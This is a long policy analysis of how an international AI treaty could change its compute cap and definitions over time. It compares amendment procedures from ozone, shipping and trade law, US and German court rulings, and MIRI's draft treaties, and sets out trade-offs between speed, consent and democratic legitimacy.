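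| The stated purpose | Preventing dangerous capabilities | Limiting large training runs |
| Duration | Indefinite | A short fixed term |
| Other mentions of run time | A clause extending the definition to later methods | A reporting duty for run time but no limit, which suggests that the cap does not apply |
| Power to interpret | A stated majority can adopt binding interpretations | Consensus only, or a ban on interpretations that add duties |

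The WTO's founding agreement lets three quarters of the members adopt an authoritative interpretation, but they may not use this power to undermine the amendment rules. An AI treaty with a similar clause would not need unanimity for every interpretation, although the United States and China would probably insist that the majority include them both.

A government may also refuse to sign a broadly worded treaty if it cannot predict how others will read its terms.

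### Speed, legal capacity and numbers

Interpretation is attractive mainly because it works when amendment is unrealistic. A New Zealand judge, ruling on a convention about child abduction, called revising its text "simply impracticable" with so many parties and concluded that its meaning had to evolve. An agreed reading also applies to all parties at once, so it avoids the two versions of a treaty that an ordinary amendment can create. If the reading turns out badly, the parties can replace it with another. One party cannot simply disown it, although a clear change in its position reduces the weight of any later practice.

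Changing a treaty's meaning without an amendment is less certain than amending it. Governments can disagree about whether they ever reached an understanding, and often no court has the power to decide. Neither the United States nor China accepts the ICJ's general jurisdiction, so an AI treaty would need its own clause on disputes. Without one, each country would apply the reading it preferred, and the other might see that as cheating.

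States with large legal departments also have an advantage. They can publish their positions, attend every technical meeting and protest in time when a rival's practice threatens their interests. A small delegation may attend the same meeting without noticing that a new interpretation is emerging. Small states have some protection because silence is not easily treated as consent, and a treaty could add more by requiring formal notice of any proposed interpretation.

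Numbers are the hardest terms to change through interpretation, because "10^24" cannot be read as 10^23. But the parties can sometimes change what a number counts. In 1960 the ICJ interpreted a rule giving committee seats to the "largest ship-owning nations". It could not change the number of seats, but its choice of registered tonnage as the measure affected which countries qualified. The parties to an AI treaty could similarly agree to count several training runs on one model as a single run, which would tighten the cap without changing the figure.

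Run-time computation shows the limits of this approach. A model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token (a word or part of a word) needs roughly 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token, so it reaches 10^24 FLOP after about 5 trillion tokens. A service with a billion users who each received 1,000 tokens a day would reach that total in five days, mostly by answering harmless questions. A workable limit would need a different figure, a time period and a rule for distinguishing one huge task from millions of small ones. The parties would have to add those by amendment.

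## What are the objections to letting treaty bodies change binding limits?

The parties to an AI treaty could limit run-time computation by ordinary amendment, but each government could refuse to ratify the amendment. Faster procedures, such as the ozone treaty's adjustments, limit that power to refuse. Critics object that a state should not have to obey a rule it never accepted, that officials should not change a limit that a legislature approved, and that some national constitutions do not allow such changes. A safeguard that answers one of these objections may not answer the others.

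### Binding a state that did not agree

Nonconsensual lawmaking, as Helfer (2007) defines it in *Nonconsensual International Lawmaking*, creates a legal obligation for a member of a treaty or organisation that has not ratified or otherwise actively accepted it. The definition covers both ozone adjustments and tacit acceptance, since silence is not active acceptance. It also covers certain amendments at the International Monetary Fund, which bind every member once three fifths of the members, with 85% of the votes, approve them. (The United States has more than 15% of the votes, so it can block these amendments alone.)

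Governments have long disliked the idea. According to a UN review published in 1985, they objected loudly when the UN Secretariat suggested that some treaties could enter into force automatically for every state that neither voted against them nor opted out.

Helfer gives practical reasons for requiring consent. A government that ratifies a rule stakes its reputation on it, and national institutions get to examine the rule first. This matters because no world police force can make a reluctant state comply. Binding states without their consent therefore extends the rule to more states, but some of them are less likely to obey it.

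The trade-off is not always severe. On 28 September 2001, after the 11 September attacks, the UN Security Council ordered all UN members to criminalise the financing of terrorism and freeze terrorist assets. It took the core of these rules from a convention that only four states had ratified at the time, though 156 had ratified it by April 2007. Helfer argues that most states had good reason to comply, because each gained from acting as long as the others did too, and the United States put pressure on those that hesitated.

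Environmental limits are harder, because a state can benefit from other countries' cuts without making its own. A binding vote stops it from staying outside the new rule but gives it a reason to cheat. The ozone treaty reduced this temptation with trade bans and funding. When Mauritania failed to comply, the other parties took away its developing-country status, which carried important benefits.

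A compute cap could resemble either case. If the United States and China both feared frontier models more than they feared each other, each would want a lower cap as long as the other kept to it, so nobody would need to outvote them. If each mainly wanted to stay ahead, a majority would have more use for a binding vote, but the vote would be less likely to work because the loser would be tempted to train in secret.

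### The case against requiring consent

Guzman (2012), in *The Case Against Consent in International Law*, argues that lawyers value consent too highly. If every affected state can refuse a change, only changes that benefit all of them will pass. Suppose a lower compute cap would benefit nine states by 10 units each and harm a tenth by 5. The group would gain 85 units, but the tenth state could refuse. The other nine could compensate it. Guzman accepts that such deals happen but thinks they are not enough to solve the world's largest problems.

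Guzman proposes a fairly modest remedy, which is for states to give more weight to soft law, the non-binding norms that international organisations and tribunals produce. This could work for good testing practice, but few governments would give up a lead in AI because a rival had promised to respect a non-binding cap. The argument about consent, however, applies more strongly to AI than to most subjects, because a compute cap keeps weakening while one state blocks a lower one.

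Nico Krisch's article *The Decay of Consent* examines where governments turn when formal law is too slow. Benvenisti and Downs, in their *Comment on Nico Krisch*, describe the article as mostly descriptive, but say it expresses concern that moving to informal institutions makes government more hierarchical. This concern is a useful warning for small states, which might insist on ratifying every change to an AI treaty. The United States and China could respond by agreeing on the limits between themselves and imposing them on everyone else through control of chip exports.

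Consent has not decayed very far in environmental treaties. Jutta Brunnée, whose work Helfer draws on, compares conferences of the parties to single-issue global legislatures and considers ordinary treaty-making too slow for environmental problems. But she found only a handful of treaties besides the ozone protocol that let a conference change equally important annexes without an opt-out, and those treaties require consensus. Almost all environmental treaties therefore still require formal consent, although regular meetings make it harder for one government to resist the general direction. Scott, in *The Dynamic Evolution of International Environmental Law*, also concludes that these innovations do not depart much from consent, and asks whether they should depart further.

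### How specific must advance consent be?

Supporters of binding votes can answer the objection about consent by saying that a state consents to the results of votes when it ratifies a treaty that provides for them. The German lawyer Christian Tomuschat, whom Helfer quotes, calls this anticipatory consent "a pure legal fiction", because accepting a procedure is different from accepting whatever it later produces. Helfer adds that, in practice, states often find it very difficult to leave a treaty.

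"Fiction" seems too strong a word for the ozone treaty. A government that ratified it knew which chemicals the parties could restrict further, what evidence they had to consider and what majority they needed. It did not know the dates or the size of the cuts, but it knew no limit could go below zero. It would have learned almost nothing from a clause that let a conference take "any further measures necessary".

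Suppose a parliament approves an AI treaty with a cap of 10^24 FLOP that two thirds of the parties can adjust. Members of parliament could reasonably expect a later cut to 10^23, since training is becoming more efficient. They would not expect a cut to 10^18, but the clause permits that too. A single H100 can reach 10^18 FLOP in about 17 minutes, so a cap that low would ban much ordinary machine learning. Advance consent would be much more convincing if the treaty also stated the cap's purpose and how far it may move.

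The right to withdraw, sometimes treated as continuing consent, protects some states more than others. The treaty would achieve little without the United States or China, so the other parties would hesitate to outvote them. A small state that imports all its chips could lose access to them by leaving, so it would probably stay and obey a limit it had opposed.

### Changing a number that a legislature approved

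The democratic objection applies even when every government agrees to a change. A parliament might debate and approve a cap of 10^24 FLOP, and officials might then lower it to 4 × 10^22 three years later to offset better training methods. The lower cap could ruin a company that had relied on the original, and no elected chamber would have voted on the change. A minister could also use the treaty body to obtain a rule that parliament had refused to pass.

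Daniel Bodansky's 1999 article *The Legitimacy of International Governance* considered what else could justify the authority of international environmental bodies as they relied less on the consent of states. Expertise is one possible justification, but it cannot settle how much risk a society should accept, as the dispute over ractopamine showed.

People may also accept a treaty body's decisions if they can take part in making them. The body can open its meetings and papers to companies, researchers and campaigners, although nobody elected these groups and the best-funded ones attend most often. People may also accept an institution because it gets results. Supporters of the ozone treaty could point to falling emissions and, eventually, a recovering ozone layer. Supporters of a successful AI treaty would have much less evidence, since its main achievement would be preventing a disaster,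 and critics could say the disaster would not have happened anyway.

Governments with few officials object on more practical grounds, because they lose their vote if they miss a meeting and, under tacit acceptance, are bound by a change if they miss the deadline to object. If four annexes to an AI treaty changed each year, one after another, with 90 days to object to each, a ministry would have an objection period running for 360 days of the year. The United States could assign a team to this work, while a small state might have one official who also covers telecommunications and chemicals.

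The treaty could help by collecting all changes into one annual package, paying for delegates' travel and sending each party a plain summary of the changes. But a proposal ready at a random point in the year would wait six months on average for the next package, and if training efficiency tripled each year, a fixed threshold would drift by a factor of 1.7 in that time.

### Methyl bromide in an American court

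The best-known constitutional test of a treaty body's decisions is *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006), a case about methyl bromide, a pesticide that developed countries had to phase out by 2005 except for critical uses. Judge Randolph wrote the ruling for the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began collecting applications from users in May 2002, and in February 2003 the United States asked the other parties for an exemption of about 10,000 tonnes. In March 2004 the parties allowed the United States 8,942 tonnes for 2005, of which at most 7,659 could be newly produced or imported. The rest had to come from existing stocks. The parties also said each country should take account of its stocks and apply an earlier decision, under which new production was acceptable only if stocks were insufficient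 and users had taken all feasible steps to reduce their needs.

The EPA's rule of December 2004 authorised the full 7,659 tonnes and let other users draw on the stocks. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, sued, arguing that the EPA had violated the parties' decisions and therefore American law. The agency would not reveal how large the stocks were, but the court thought they were probably at least as large as the whole exemption for 2005.

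The NRDC first had to show that the rule harmed its members. Its expert expected the new production to cause more than 10 deaths and 2,000 non-fatal skin cancers. The court dismissed the case because the risk to each member was small. It reconsidered after the EPA's own expert said that lifetime risk was a better measure than annual risk. On that basis, two to four of the group's nearly half a million members would develop cancer, which was enough for the case to proceed.

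The NRDC then lost on the main question. The court held that the parties' decisions "are not 'law' within the meaning of the Clean Air Act", which applies the ozone treaty in the United States, and that federal courts could not enforce them. The treaty left the parties to decide which uses were critical and set no conditions for them to interpret, so the court called it an "agreement to agree". The judges also noted that the other parties had approved exemptions for 2006 without starting non-compliance proceedings against the United States.

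The court read the statute and the treaty in a way that avoided a constitutional problem. If the decisions were law, either Congress had given law-making power to an international body, or it had allowed changes to a treaty without the president's signature and the Senate's approval. Randolph gave the example of a treaty with France and Germany to save fuel, whose members later agreed on a speed limit of 45 miles per hour. In his example, nobody would think the agreement had changed American law. The court did not decide whether Congress could ever delegate law-making power to an international body.

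### What the ruling left open

Both sides accepted that the decisions on critical uses were not adjustments, so the court never ruled on whether adjustments are enforceable. The argument for enforcing adjustments is stronger, because under the treaty they "shall be binding on all Parties", and the Clean Air Act defines the treaty to include them. But the constitutional worry applies to adjustments too. In a comment on Opinio Juris' *NRDC v. EPA*, a blog post about the case, law professor John Knox argued that, by the court's reasoning, adjustments would either have to be mere political commitments, despite the treaty's wording, or raise the same constitutional problems.

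Duncan Hollis, who wrote the post, had advised the US delegation when the parties agreed on the exemptions. He had never heard anyone suggest that the parties' decisions had no legal force. A decision can bind a country internationally even if that country's courts cannot enforce it, as with WTO rulings. Hollis feared that other courts would treat aviation standards, shipping rules and the whaling moratorium as merely political. Judge Harry Edwards, who agreed with the result, tried to prevent this by describing the holding as "precise and limited".

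Cotter (2008), in *Unconstitutionally Limiting Congressional Treaty Power*, thinks the speed-limit comparison is unfair because the ozone treaty expressly banned methyl bromide and let the parties decide the exceptions. That criticism is good, but Cotter's broader claim that treaties become American law without any legislation is much weaker. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a judgment of the International Court of Justice was not enforceable in American courts without an act of Congress, although it bound the United States internationally.

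Curtis Bradley, an American law professor, had proposed a similar solution to the delegation problem before either ruling. An international body's decisions would take effect inside the United States only once Congress or the executive put them into law. This would protect the Constitution but delay changes under the treaty. If the parties lowered a compute cap, the United States would be bound under international law, but an American developer might lawfully train above the new cap until domestic law changed. China would have little reason to reduce its own training in the meantime.

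Congress could avoid the delay by passing a law in advance that covers future adjustments, as the general definition in the Clean Air Act does. For methyl bromide, however, it told the EPA to follow the treaty's schedule as it stood on 21 October 1998 and not to go further, so a later adjustment tightening the schedule would probably have required another act of Congress. Edward Swaine, whose 2004 article on international delegations the court cited, observed that treaties very rarely let a large majority change the rules without either ratification or a right to object. American courts have therefore had few chances to decide how such a change would work in domestic law.

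David Livshiz, another commenter on Opinio Juris, thought the judges may also have been reacting to the lack of administrative safeguards in international bodies. American agencies normally have to publish a proposed rule and consider comments on it. The EPA did so for methyl bromide, but only in August 2004, after the parties had fixed the quantities. Livshiz suggested a similar procedure for international rule-making. An AI treaty could adopt one for its annexes, though public comments on how inspectors detect secret training might help somebody evade detection.

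### The 2026 petition on refrigerants

Even when Congress sets the limits itself, someone may object to the power it gives an agency. A 2020 US law requires an 85% cut in HFCs, the refrigerants covered by the Kigali Amendment, by 2036. The law sets the percentage for each period, and the EPA divides the permitted amount among companies as allowances. In its *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2026), Choice Refrigerants asked the Supreme Court to hear its claim that Congress had given the agency no guidance on how to divide about 98% of the allowances.

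Under the Supreme Court's usual test, Congress may delegate a decision if it supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide it. In August 2025 the D.C. Circuit found that the law on HFC allowances met this test. Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Skips Challenge to Federal Agency Power (Correct)* quotes Judge Florence Pan's description of the law as "a detailed program for capping and trading HFC allowances". On 22 June 2026 the Supreme Court refused to hear the case, according to The Climate Litigation Database's *IGas Holdings, Inc. v. EPA*. The justices thereby avoided a broader dispute, as Clark (2026) notes in *Supreme Court rebuffs bid to curb EPA climate authority*. Their refusal leaves the law in place but does not endorse the D.C. Circuit's reasoning.

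The case concerned an American agency's power to distribute allowances, so it has little bearing on an international body's power to change the total. But it suggests how to write a law that implements an AI treaty. Congress could instruct an agency to adopt adjustments that keep the cap equivalent to 10^24 FLOP at the date of signing. That would be a clearer principle than "as necessary for safety", and courts could check whether an adjustment followed it. However, this instruction would prevent the agency from adopting a cut that the parties wanted because the original cap had proved too high.

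### The German court and the EU-Canada agreement

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court dealt with a similar problem in the trade agreement between the EU and Canada (CETA), before the agreement's joint committee had taken any decisions. The committee could change some of CETA's annexes and protocols. Germany had no guaranteed seat on it, so the German parliament might have had no way to influence a change.

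In October 2016 the court allowed the German government to approve the provisional application of most of the agreement, but set conditions. The committee's decisions had to retain an adequate democratic link to Germany, and Germany had to be able to end its own provisional application. The judges suggested that EU governments could create the link by agreeing unanimously on the EU's position before the committee changed an annex. The governments then said they would decide by common accord where a matter fell within national powers. The court dismissed the complaints in February 2022, more than four years after provisional application began.

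The American judges asked what legal effect a treaty body's decision had at home, while the German judges wanted control over how their side voted. The German solution works for CETA because its committee needs the agreement of both the EU and Canada. If Germany withholds its consent in Brussels, the EU cannot agree and the annex stays unchanged. In an AI treaty with majority voting, the same rule could leave the EU unable to vote while the other parties changed the cap.

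### What each safeguard costs

| Safeguard | Objection it addresses | Cost in speed | Cost in uniformity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-out | Consent | The length of the objection period | High, because objectors keep the old limit |
| Double majority | Consent, for groups of states | No extra step, but more states can block a change | None |
| Fixed range for the limit | All three | None inside the range; a full amendment outside it | None inside the range |
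| Notice to legislatures | Democratic legitimacy | None if notice comes before the vote | None |
| Expiry of unratified changes | Democratic legitimacy, and partly the constitutional objection | None at first, but the change may lapse | None until a change lapses |

Letting states opt out of a change would address the objection about consent most directly, but in an AI treaty it would give each leading power something close to a veto. A temporary exemption, like the one-year delay in SOLAS, would weaken the treaty less. A developer could still use the extra year to complete a large training run, so the delay would suit reporting rules better than the cap.

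Double majorities do nothing for legislatures, because they count the votes of governments.

A range fixed in the treaty is more promising. A parliament could approve a cap of 10^24 FLOP and allow the parties to move it anywhere between 10^23 and 10^25. This would rule out the 10^18 cap, make advance consent fairly specific and give courts a boundary to enforce. But if the parties lowered the cap to hold capability constant, they could soon reach the bottom of the range. This would take 2.1 years if training efficiency tripled each year, and one year if it grew tenfold. A wider range would last longer but give parliament less control.

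The treaty could instead limit the speed of change, for example by letting the parties cut the cap by no more than two-thirds in any year. The parties could keep cutting indefinitely under this rule, but if ordinary progress already required the maximum cut every year, they could never make the additional cut needed to offset a breakthrough like the Transformer.

Notifying legislatures need not slow the process. If a treaty circulates proposals six months before the vote, as the ozone treaty does, governments can send them to their parliaments the same day. Members could then question ministers and instruct them how to vote, which is much more useful than learning the result afterwards. But if their country were outvoted, their instructions would not change the outcome.

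Under an expiry rule, a change would apply at once but lapse after, say, two years unless enough states ratified it. This would give legislatures a real decision without delaying an urgent cut. US courts could enforce the temporary limit only if Congress had authorised it in advance. States could also help end a cut by not ratifying it, and a cut could lapse by accident because governments can take a long time to ratify even changes they do not oppose, as they did with the Doha Amendment. A cap that had been cut to a third of its old level would then triple overnight. Counting only ratifications from states that host frontier training would reduce the risk of accidental expiry, but it would also let one of those states end the cut by not ratifying it.

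## How could these procedures be combined in an AI treaty?

MIRI has published two drafts of its treaty. The earlier one lets a majority of a 15-member council change a limit, while the later one requires the United States and China to agree.

### What the existing texts provide

The earlier draft, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its council consists of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten members elected by the parties. The treaty's technical staff propose changes to thresholds, definitions and inspection methods. If the council doesn't reach consensus within 24 hours, a majority of the members present and voting decides. Neither the United States nor China has a veto. Ten members make a quorum, so six votes could be enough to change the cap on training. Six members could also prevent a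 vote by staying away.

The main text of the online draft is much harder to change. Under *Article XIV*, a third of the parties must support considering an amendment, and every party must then accept it. If the council recommends the amendment, it passes unless any party rejects it within 90 days. The parties also meet every three years to review the treaty.

The online draft is less clear about who controls the annexes. It lets the council approve new definitions but has the conference of all parties revise annexes on the council's recommendation. The precise definition of an AI chip is supposed to go in an annex, so both bodies could claim the right to change it.

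In the November 2025 paper, Scher and colleagues replaced this council with one that initially contains only the United States and China. The council decides by consensus, and its amendments take effect immediately. Other parties receive the text with an explanation and can make recommendations, which the council may ignore. A party that dislikes an amendment can leave, but it must give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. Two governments could therefore rewrite the whole treaty for everyone else. MIRI's *Summary*, published in May 2026, keeps the consensus rule.

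The paper does not make clear whether the council must approve technical changes. Article III has the technical body propose new definitions, which suggests that the council must approve them. Article XIV allows the technical body to change definitions itself, subject to a veto, so a change would take effect if Washington and Beijing said nothing.

All parties to the Council of Europe's AI convention must accept an amendment, and the convention has no regular reviews. According to the text published by the European Commission, its conference of the parties meets when necessary, or when a majority of the parties or the Committee of Ministers requests it. The conference can propose amendments and recommend interpretations, but it cannot make either binding.

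### Does consensus protect a limit?

Scher and colleagues give two reasons for their small council. Fewer governments have to agree to a change, so the treaty can adapt faster. Because both governments must agree, the treaty is also "resilient to short-term pressures to relax thresholds".

Requiring consensus makes the cap hard to raise, but it does not stop developers from reaching the level of capability the cap was meant to prevent. As training becomes more efficient, the same cap allows more capable systems, so a government that wants looser limits can refuse a lower cap and wait.

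Aarne and Petrie reach nearly the opposite conclusion from MIRI about the effect of consensus. They argue that if every member of a group must approve a new restriction, the most risk-tolerant member sets the level of risk for all of them.

MIRI's paper contains some protection against this besides its ban on research into more efficient training. Article IV requires written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors for every training run above 10^22 FLOP. If China blocked a cut in the cap to 3 × 10^23, American inspectors could still refuse to approve Chinese runs above that figure. But China could retaliate by refusing all American runs that need approval, including quite small ones. The inspectors also couldn't block runs below 10^22 FLOP, and models trained with that little compute would keep improving as well.

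A better solution would be to keep the consensus rule but change what happens when the two powers disagree. Suppose the treaty cut the cap by two thirds every year unless both agreed otherwise. A government that refused every proposal would then face the stricter limit. MIRI's argument would be sound for such a cap, because neither power could loosen it alone, either by proposing a change or by blocking one.

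Aarne and Petrie describe a way to build this kind of default into hardware. Each chip would contain a processor that enforces rules on what the chip may compute and accepts new rules only with cryptographic signatures from the approving states. Each set of rules would expire after, say, three months. Without new signatures, the chip would lock or fall back on a restrictive basic set of rules.

One state could then shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign, which would be particularly dangerous if it had secretly freed its own chips from the signature requirement. Aarne and Petrie suggest letting some fraction of the approving states, such as a majority, extend the old rules. But with only two powers, a majority is both of them, so either could still cause a shutdown. If one signature were enough, a state could agree to stricter rules and quietly extend the old ones in its own data centres.

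The hardware also can't determine which chips need such a processor. A country that makes its own chips could leave the processor out, so Aarne and Petrie expect the thresholds for the chips the agreement covers to be "continuously renegotiated" by states.

### Making it easier to tighten than to loosen

A treaty could also require different majorities for tightening and loosening its limits. For example, a majority of the council might be able to lower the cap, while raising it would require consensus. Neither MIRI draft does this. The online draft also leaves a gap, because a simple majority of the council could raise the cap for everyone, while exempting a single medical model from it takes two thirds.

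Aarne and Petrie consider a one-way rule that runs in the opposite direction. Chips would start with very strict rules that could only be loosened, so buyers would not have to fear that an update would cripple their hardware. The main drawback, as Aarne and Petrie recognise, is that better algorithms could make computations below the original threshold dangerous.

Both leading powers would have reasons to refuse a rule that favours tightening. The United States has the most computing power and would give up the most with each cut. China might fear that a cap that falls more easily than it rises would keep it permanently in second place. Each would also worry about restrictions aimed at it. Aarne and Petrie give the example of a rule that throttles a type of chip used mainly in one country. Smaller states have less to lose at first, but they might object once the cap began to affect their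 universities and hospitals.

The rule could also weaken the treaty before anyone signed it. A government that expects a cap to be hard to raise will bargain for a higher one. If training efficiency tripled each year, settling on a cap of 10^25 FLOP instead of 10^24 would let developers reach the same capabilities about two years sooner.

States might accept a narrower rule that would make a cut easy only if it kept permitted capability at the level the parties accepted when they signed. Going below or above that level would require the consent of both powers. The parties would still argue about how fast training was improving, but a government could not describe such a cut as a new concession.

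### Cutting the cap from 10^24 to 3 × 10^23 FLOP

Suppose the parties want to lower the cap from 10^24 to 3 × 10^23 FLOP. This 3.3-fold cut offsets about 13 months of progress if efficiency triples each year. If the procedure takes longer than that, the new cap will permit more capable models when it takes effect than the old cap did when the change was proposed.

The table therefore counts from the proposal. The shipping and ozone procedures both require six months' circulation before a vote, which the table includes.

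| Procedure | Shortest time | Drift meanwhile | Who can block the cut | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratification by every party | No fixed minimum; two years would be quick | 9× in two years | Any party | Every party, or none |
| Silence, as in MARPOL | 22 months | 7.5× | A third of the parties, or states with half of the world's AI computing power | Every party that does not object |
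| Adjustment, as in the Montreal Protocol | About 14 months | 3.6× | More than a third of those voting, or half of either group of states | Every party |
| Council majority, as in MIRI's online draft | About a day | Almost none | Half of the members voting, or six members who stay away | Every party |
| Automatic formula | A year to reach 3.3 × 10^23, in quarterly steps | Up to 1.3× between steps | Nobody alone; stopping it takes two thirds of the parties, including both powers | Every party |

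Under the MARPOL-style procedure, the new cap would permit models that would have needed 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP at the time of the proposal, more than twice the old limit. Under the Montreal-style adjustment, the equivalent figure would be 1.1 × 10^24, roughly the same as the old limit. Both procedures could still work if the parties anticipated the delay and made a deeper cut. Under the MARPOL-style procedure, they would have to vote for a cap of about 1.3 × 10^23 to end up with the equivalent of 10^24, and for an even lower cap to make any real reduction.

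Suppose one of the two leading powers objects. If every party must ratify, the cap stays at 10^24 for everyone. Under the shipping rules, an American objection would probably stop the cut for everyone because of the computing-power test. A Chinese objection would exempt only China, but the United States would then have good reason to object too. The old cap would survive in either case, and the parties might not find out until 16 months after the proposal.

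Under a Montreal-style adjustment, the objecting power would have a veto if the two powers voted as a separate group. Otherwise, the other parties could outvote it, and it would have to obey, cheat or leave. A council majority would put it in the same position within a day, with no time to negotiate.

Aarne and Petrie offer a simple model for judging the risk that a power would cheat. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each side. Secretly breaking it starts a race, which is worth

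W × (1 − d) × p

Here W is the value of winning the race, d is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, and p is the chance that the side that cheats first wins. With W at 1.5 and d at 10%, cheating is worthwhile only if p is above 74%. If other states then impose a cut that reduces the agreement's value to the outvoted power from 1 to 0.8, the threshold falls to 59%. These numbers are illustrative. The model also treats losing the race as no better than catastrophe, which probably makes cheating look less tempting than it is.

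The automatic formula avoids imposing new caps on either power by vote. Both powers would have accepted the whole schedule when they ratified the treaty, and their legislatures could have read every future cap before approving it. An objecting power could still leave, but it could not claim that other states had changed the terms.

The formula's weakness is that it depends on an assumed rate of progress. A schedule that divides the cap by three each year would reach 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP after three years. If efficiency had improved by only 1.6× a year, the cap would be about seven times lower than needed to hold capability constant. If it had improved by 10× a year, the cap would be 37 times too high.

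The schedule also couldn't run for long. After a little over four years, the cap would fall to 10^22 FLOP, the level at which monitoring begins in MIRI's drafts. If the monitoring threshold fell at the same rate, it would by then be 10^20 FLOP, which a single H100 at full speed can do in about 28 hours, and many hobbyists would have to report their work. A schedule of about three years, followed by a decision on the next one, would be more realistic. If the parties fail to agree, the last cap should stay in force, although it would gradually become outdated, as any fixed number would.

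### A procedure for each layer

The notes to MIRI's online draft suggest different procedures for different definitions, depending on their impact and how quickly technology might affect them. The same idea can apply to the whole treaty.

| Layer | Procedure | Who must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and voting rules | Ordinary amendment | Both leading powers and three quarters of all parties, by ratification |
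| Core duties | Ordinary amendment, with early application where possible | The same |
| Definitions and conversion rates | Adjustment at an annual conference | Two thirds of the parties, including both powers |
| Compute cap and monitoring line | Automatic quarterly cuts for three years | Nobody; changing the schedule takes two thirds of the parties, including both powers |
| Test methods and reporting forms | The technical body decides, and the change takes effect after 60 days | Nobody, unless either power or a third of the parties objects |

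An amendment to the treaty's purpose or core duties would bind every party once enough had ratified it, so all parties would remain under the same version of the treaty. Small states could object that this lets others change the basic bargain without their consent. But they would have more influence than under the rules in MIRI's paper, where the two powers need no other state's agreement.

The best argument against requiring ratification to change these layers is that AI could change. The treaty's main duties depend on training runs being large and needing many specialised chips. Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would not withstand a new method that needed far less computing power. The parties would then need new duties within months. A general ban on dangerous capabilities, whatever the method, would cover part of this gap, but it would not give inspectors the right to visit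 the places they would need to check. Even so, allowing a quick vote to change core duties would require parliaments to accept in advance obligations they could not foresee, and many would probably refuse. A limit on run-time computation would also need ratification unless the original treaty listed it, as the ozone treaty listed halons.

Choosing a procedure for amending definitions is harder. A broader definition of "training" could make a profitable activity illegal, and a new conversion rate for 8-bit operations could double the cap in practice. These effects are a strong reason to require ratification, but developers can redesign their methods around a definition much faster than parliaments can approve a new one. Requiring both powers to vote in favor is a compromise, though an outdated definition will then survive for as long as it benefits one of them.

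One serious objection to the automatic cuts is that an agreement may only need to control the most powerful models of the day, rather than hold capability at a fixed level for ever. Aarne and Petrie take this view because they think actors with the most computing power will usually stay ahead and can use their models to defend against weaker ones. This argument suits a treaty that regulates frontier AI but not a ban, because under a ban no lawful developer would be far enough ahead to provide the defence.

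The other objection is that training compute may be the wrong thing to measure. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out that a system's abilities increasingly depend on the software around a model and the computing power used to run it, and doubts that letting a regulator update the criteria would easily solve the problem. The objection is a good one, since the parties could lower the compute cap on schedule every quarter and still miss the most dangerous systems.

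*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty that relies less on the exact compute threshold. Crossing the threshold would trigger audits, and an international network of AI safety institutes could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. An outdated threshold would then do less damage, provided it was low enough that dangerous models were still audited. But the two powers would probably fight over a decision to pause a training run as hard as they would over a cap.

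Tests determine which models pass, so delegating test methods carries some risk, even though they look like the safest layer to delegate. Under a silence rule, a weak new test could be adopted because busy governments did not read it. The technical body could reduce this risk by running the old and new tests side by side for a few months and publishing how often their results differ. It should also keep some of the test questions secret.

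### Emergency changes

Both MIRI drafts let the Director-General, who heads the technical body, change the training thresholds immediately where "inaction poses a security risk". The same power covers the size of chip clusters that need monitoring and the boundaries of restricted research. A change lasts 30 days unless the council agrees to keep it, which requires a majority of the council in the online draft and every member in the paper.

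Thirty days is probably too short for an emergency cut. A cluster of 1,000 H100s working at half speed takes about 23 days to reach 10^24 FLOP. If the cut lapsed, a developer that had waited could complete a run at the old limit less than a month later. The UN's scientific panel took about two months to assess the OpenAI incident of 2026. Ninety days would give governments time to read an assessment before deciding.

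The drafts also leave several questions open:

- The Director-General may make "changes", which could include raising a limit. A government might claim that it urgently needed a larger model for cyber defence. The power should cover only stricter limits.
- Neither text prevents the Director-General from issuing the same change again on day 31, which would make the council's vote pointless. A renewal should require new evidence.
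- A run might already have used 5 × 10^23 FLOP when the cap fell to 3 × 10^23. The treaty should specify whether the developer must stop, and what happens to the unfinished model.
- In Scher and colleagues' version, each council member can veto the technical body's decisions. The United States or China might argue that this allows it to cancel an emergency cut on the first day.

One objection is that a single official, the Director-General, could halt a whole industry. In the paper's version, both powers would have to agree to remove the Director-General, so a government that thought this authority was being abused might have no quick remedy. The treaty could require a second signature from the chair of the scientific panel and make the Director-General give the council written reasons within two days. It could also let the two powers cancel the cut at any time by agreement. If either could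 cancel it alone, the cut would last only as long as both accepted it.

### Applying limits before ratification

The treaty would be at its weakest between signature and entry into force, when its cap would already be going out of date. MIRI's definitions make this period more dangerous because they count any model created before entry into force as an existing model, which makes its original training lawful however large it was. Companies would therefore have a strong reason to finish the largest runs they could before the treaty took effect.

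Provisional application would remove most of this incentive if it began on the day of signature. The definition of an existing model should use the same date, and the automatic cuts should also start then, so a treaty that took two years to enter into force would begin with a cap of about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP. The Council of Europe's convention has no clause on provisional application.

A state can normally end provisional application just by giving notice. An AI power could therefore use the waiting period to prepare and then leave without the 12 months' notice and surrender of chips that MIRI's drafts require of full parties. Negotiators can agree on a different rule, such as six months' notice during which inspections continue.

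Domestic law may be a bigger obstacle. A government that applies a cap provisionally must stop its companies from training large models before its legislature approves the treaty, and it may have no legal power to do so. Reporting and inspection of state-owned data centres could begin sooner, because a government can usually order those itself.

The parties could treat later amendments in the same way, applying a new duty provisionally once both leading powers had given notice that they would observe it, so that neither had to restrain itself alone. If both gave notice on the day of adoption, six months after the proposal, a fixed cap would have drifted by a factor of 1.7, compared with a factor of 9 over two years of ratification. Either power could still withdraw its notice, so each would want inspections to begin on the same day as the duty.
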